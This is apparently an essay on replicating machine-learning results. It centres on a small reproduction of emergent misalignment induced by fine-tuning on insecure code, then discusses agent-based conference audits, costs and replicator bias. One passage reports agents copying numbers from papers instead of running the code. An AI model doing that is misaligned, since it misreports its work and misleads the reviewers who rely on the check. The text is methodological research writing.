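A blog post, *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, describes a much smaller attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment from insecure code. Its author fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for one epoch on the original 6,000 examples, using one rented GPU. To fit the model into memory, the author used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the original weights in four bits each. The author also fine-tuned a control model on secure code. Each model answered each of 85 questions 25 times.

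| Model | Answers judged misaligned | Answers that contained code |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on insecure code | 18% | 57% |
| Trained on secure code | 12% | 54% |
| Not fine-tuned | 3% | 0.3% |

The model trained on insecure code looked six times as misaligned as the original. But both fine-tuned models answered more than half of the questions with code, even one about how to make money quickly. Once the author removed those answers, the difference between the two largely disappeared. If the author hadn't used a control model and read the answers, the post might have reported a successful replication.

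The failure proves little about the original claim. With one model for each condition and a scatter of 3 points between runs, a gap of 6 points is only 1.4 standard errors, so the experiment could neither confirm nor exclude a modest effect. The low-precision weights, or differences in software or hardware, may also have changed what the model learned. The author suggests that LoRA may be too weak to produce the effect, but reports using the same LoRA settings as the original paper, so LoRA alone can't explain why the results differ. To find the cause, the author would have to change one thing at a time, starting by running the same code with full-precision weights on a larger machine.

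Other replications provide stronger evidence. When Golechha and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on the insecure code, its overall misalignment score rose by about 4 points. Rao and colleagues also produced the effect, using risky financial advice.

### Who can run one during review

Reviewers could afford the cheapest version of the 18-run design, but few have time to get unfamiliar code working. Iversen and colleagues say that even reading the code carefully is too much work for most volunteers.

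The authors can run the grid fastest because they already have working code. Their runs are not independent, but a reviewer can remove much of their freedom to choose favorable results by specifying the learning rates and seeds and asking for every result. Even where the rules allow such a request, the authors may have only a week or two to reply.

Conferences have begun to rerun experiments themselves. At STAI-X 2026, Dong and colleagues used AI agents to check 133 figures and tables from 36 accepted papers before publication. Each paper's authors first completed a checklist with the command for each result, its expected output and running time, and any limits on reproducing it. An agent then had up to 30 minutes to rerun each result. It produced new output for 48 and failed for 85. A second agent judged that 68 of the failures needed no action from the authors, often because the checklist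 had already explained the limitation. Three of the successful checks did need action. After human review, ten papers received 20 requests for a correction or clarification. The conference closed all 20, though it never fully reproduced some of the results.

The 30-minute limit allows at most one short LoRA run. Such an audit can find missing code and wrong numbers, but it would usually miss a cherry-picked configuration, because the published code does produce the published result. At MLSys 2026, where authors also answered an agent's findings, the agent sometimes read the authors' training logs instead of repeating the training. Reading logs takes less compute, and a log of every run could reveal more about selection than one successful rerun.

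Most larger efforts start after a paper has been accepted. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that participants in Hugging Face's 19-day challenge used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of them and at least one falsified or contested claim in 23%. Hugging Face offered the first 750 participants $20 each in computing credit. At $2 per GPU-hour, each credit would pay for 10 hours, enough for 18 of the shortest LoRA runs but not 18 of the longest.

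Replicators can formally publish their results through the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* makes the challenge an official track of the 2026 conference and invites confirmations as well as failed replications, so replicators have less reason to look for a failure. But the journal TMLR must accept each paper first, which makes this route too slow for a reviewer who has to decide within weeks.

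### How reliably AI agents rerun papers

AI agents could do much of this work. Claude Opus 4.6 already ran most of the UK researchers' experiments and wrote most of their code. Salunkhe and colleagues asked four agents to reproduce results from 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers, with one attempt per paper. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results when the authors had released code, data and trained models, and 27% when it had to train the model itself, as a re-sweep requires. When there was no code, the best rate was 15%.

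The agents rarely ran out of computing time. Failed attempts used 29% of their budget on average, and the most common error was writing the whole method without checking any part against the paper's numbers. None of the four agents was among the strongest models available in 2026, so stronger agents should do better. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Hughes (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter agent that beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at replicating papers it had not seen in training. An automated judge scored the quality of those replications, so the result doesn't measure how often the agent recovered the published numbers.

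When an agent fails to reproduce most correct results but reproduces almost no wrong ones, its success is much more informative than its failure. Suppose that 20% of headline results are wrong, and that an agent reproduces 27% of the correct ones and 2% of the wrong ones. The 20% and the 2% are invented for illustration. A failed attempt then raises the probability that a result is wrong only from 20% to 25%, while a successful one lowers it to about 2%.

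A success counts only if the agent ran the experiment. Dong and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents sometimes copied numbers from the paper when missing files kept them from running the code. Salunkhe and colleagues guarded against this by having a separate model trace each number to the logs and award no points for copied ones. In a re-sweep, copying is less of a risk for the neighbouring configurations, because the paper often reports no numbers for them.

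### Cost, closed models and the replicator's own choices

People usually object that repeating experiments costs too much. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), reports that SAI, an organisation with a University of Chicago co-founder, tried to rerun all 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at ICML 2026. SAI completed 105 reruns, and only eight reproduced more than 80% of a paper's claims. It estimated the median cost of a full rerun at $8,900, and 17 papers would have cost more than $100,000 each.

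These figures cover all the experiments in a paper, but a re-sweep needs only the one behind the main claim. The replicator can start by running the method and the baseline with three seeds each at the headline learning rate, which takes 2 to 7.5 GPU-hours with short LoRA runs, and test other learning rates only if there is an effect. For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on more than 100 million tokens, even those six runs may need more compute than the replicator has. The only option then is to use a smaller model, but a failure to reproduce the effect may be due to the smaller size.

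Closed models are harder to re-sweep. Golechha and colleagues had neither Claude's weights nor the details of Anthropic's training, so they could test whether the effect occurs elsewhere but not whether Anthropic had measured it correctly. A provider may also withdraw a model, as happened with models that four of the ICML papers used. For such papers, only the authors or the provider can rerun the original experiment, so readers depend on their logs. Authors can reduce the problem by including at least one open model.

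Replicators can select results too. A replicator who expects a defence to fail can choose very high learning rates, stop after the first bad seed or switch to a stricter judge. The written plan prevents most of this, especially if the authors can object to the grid before the runs begin. The authors' knowledge also helps to avoid false alarms. Dong and colleagues repeated the audit of the ten papers with problems, both with the authors' checklist and with a blank one. The agents judged that the authors needed to act in 58% of assessments with the completed checklist and 72% with the blank one.

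A second replicator is the best check on the first one's choices. In the ICML challenge, independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, about one in nine of those examined. If two re-sweeps disagree, the replicators should be able to find where they differed by comparing their plans and logs. A few runs that change only that one thing can then settle which re-sweep was right.
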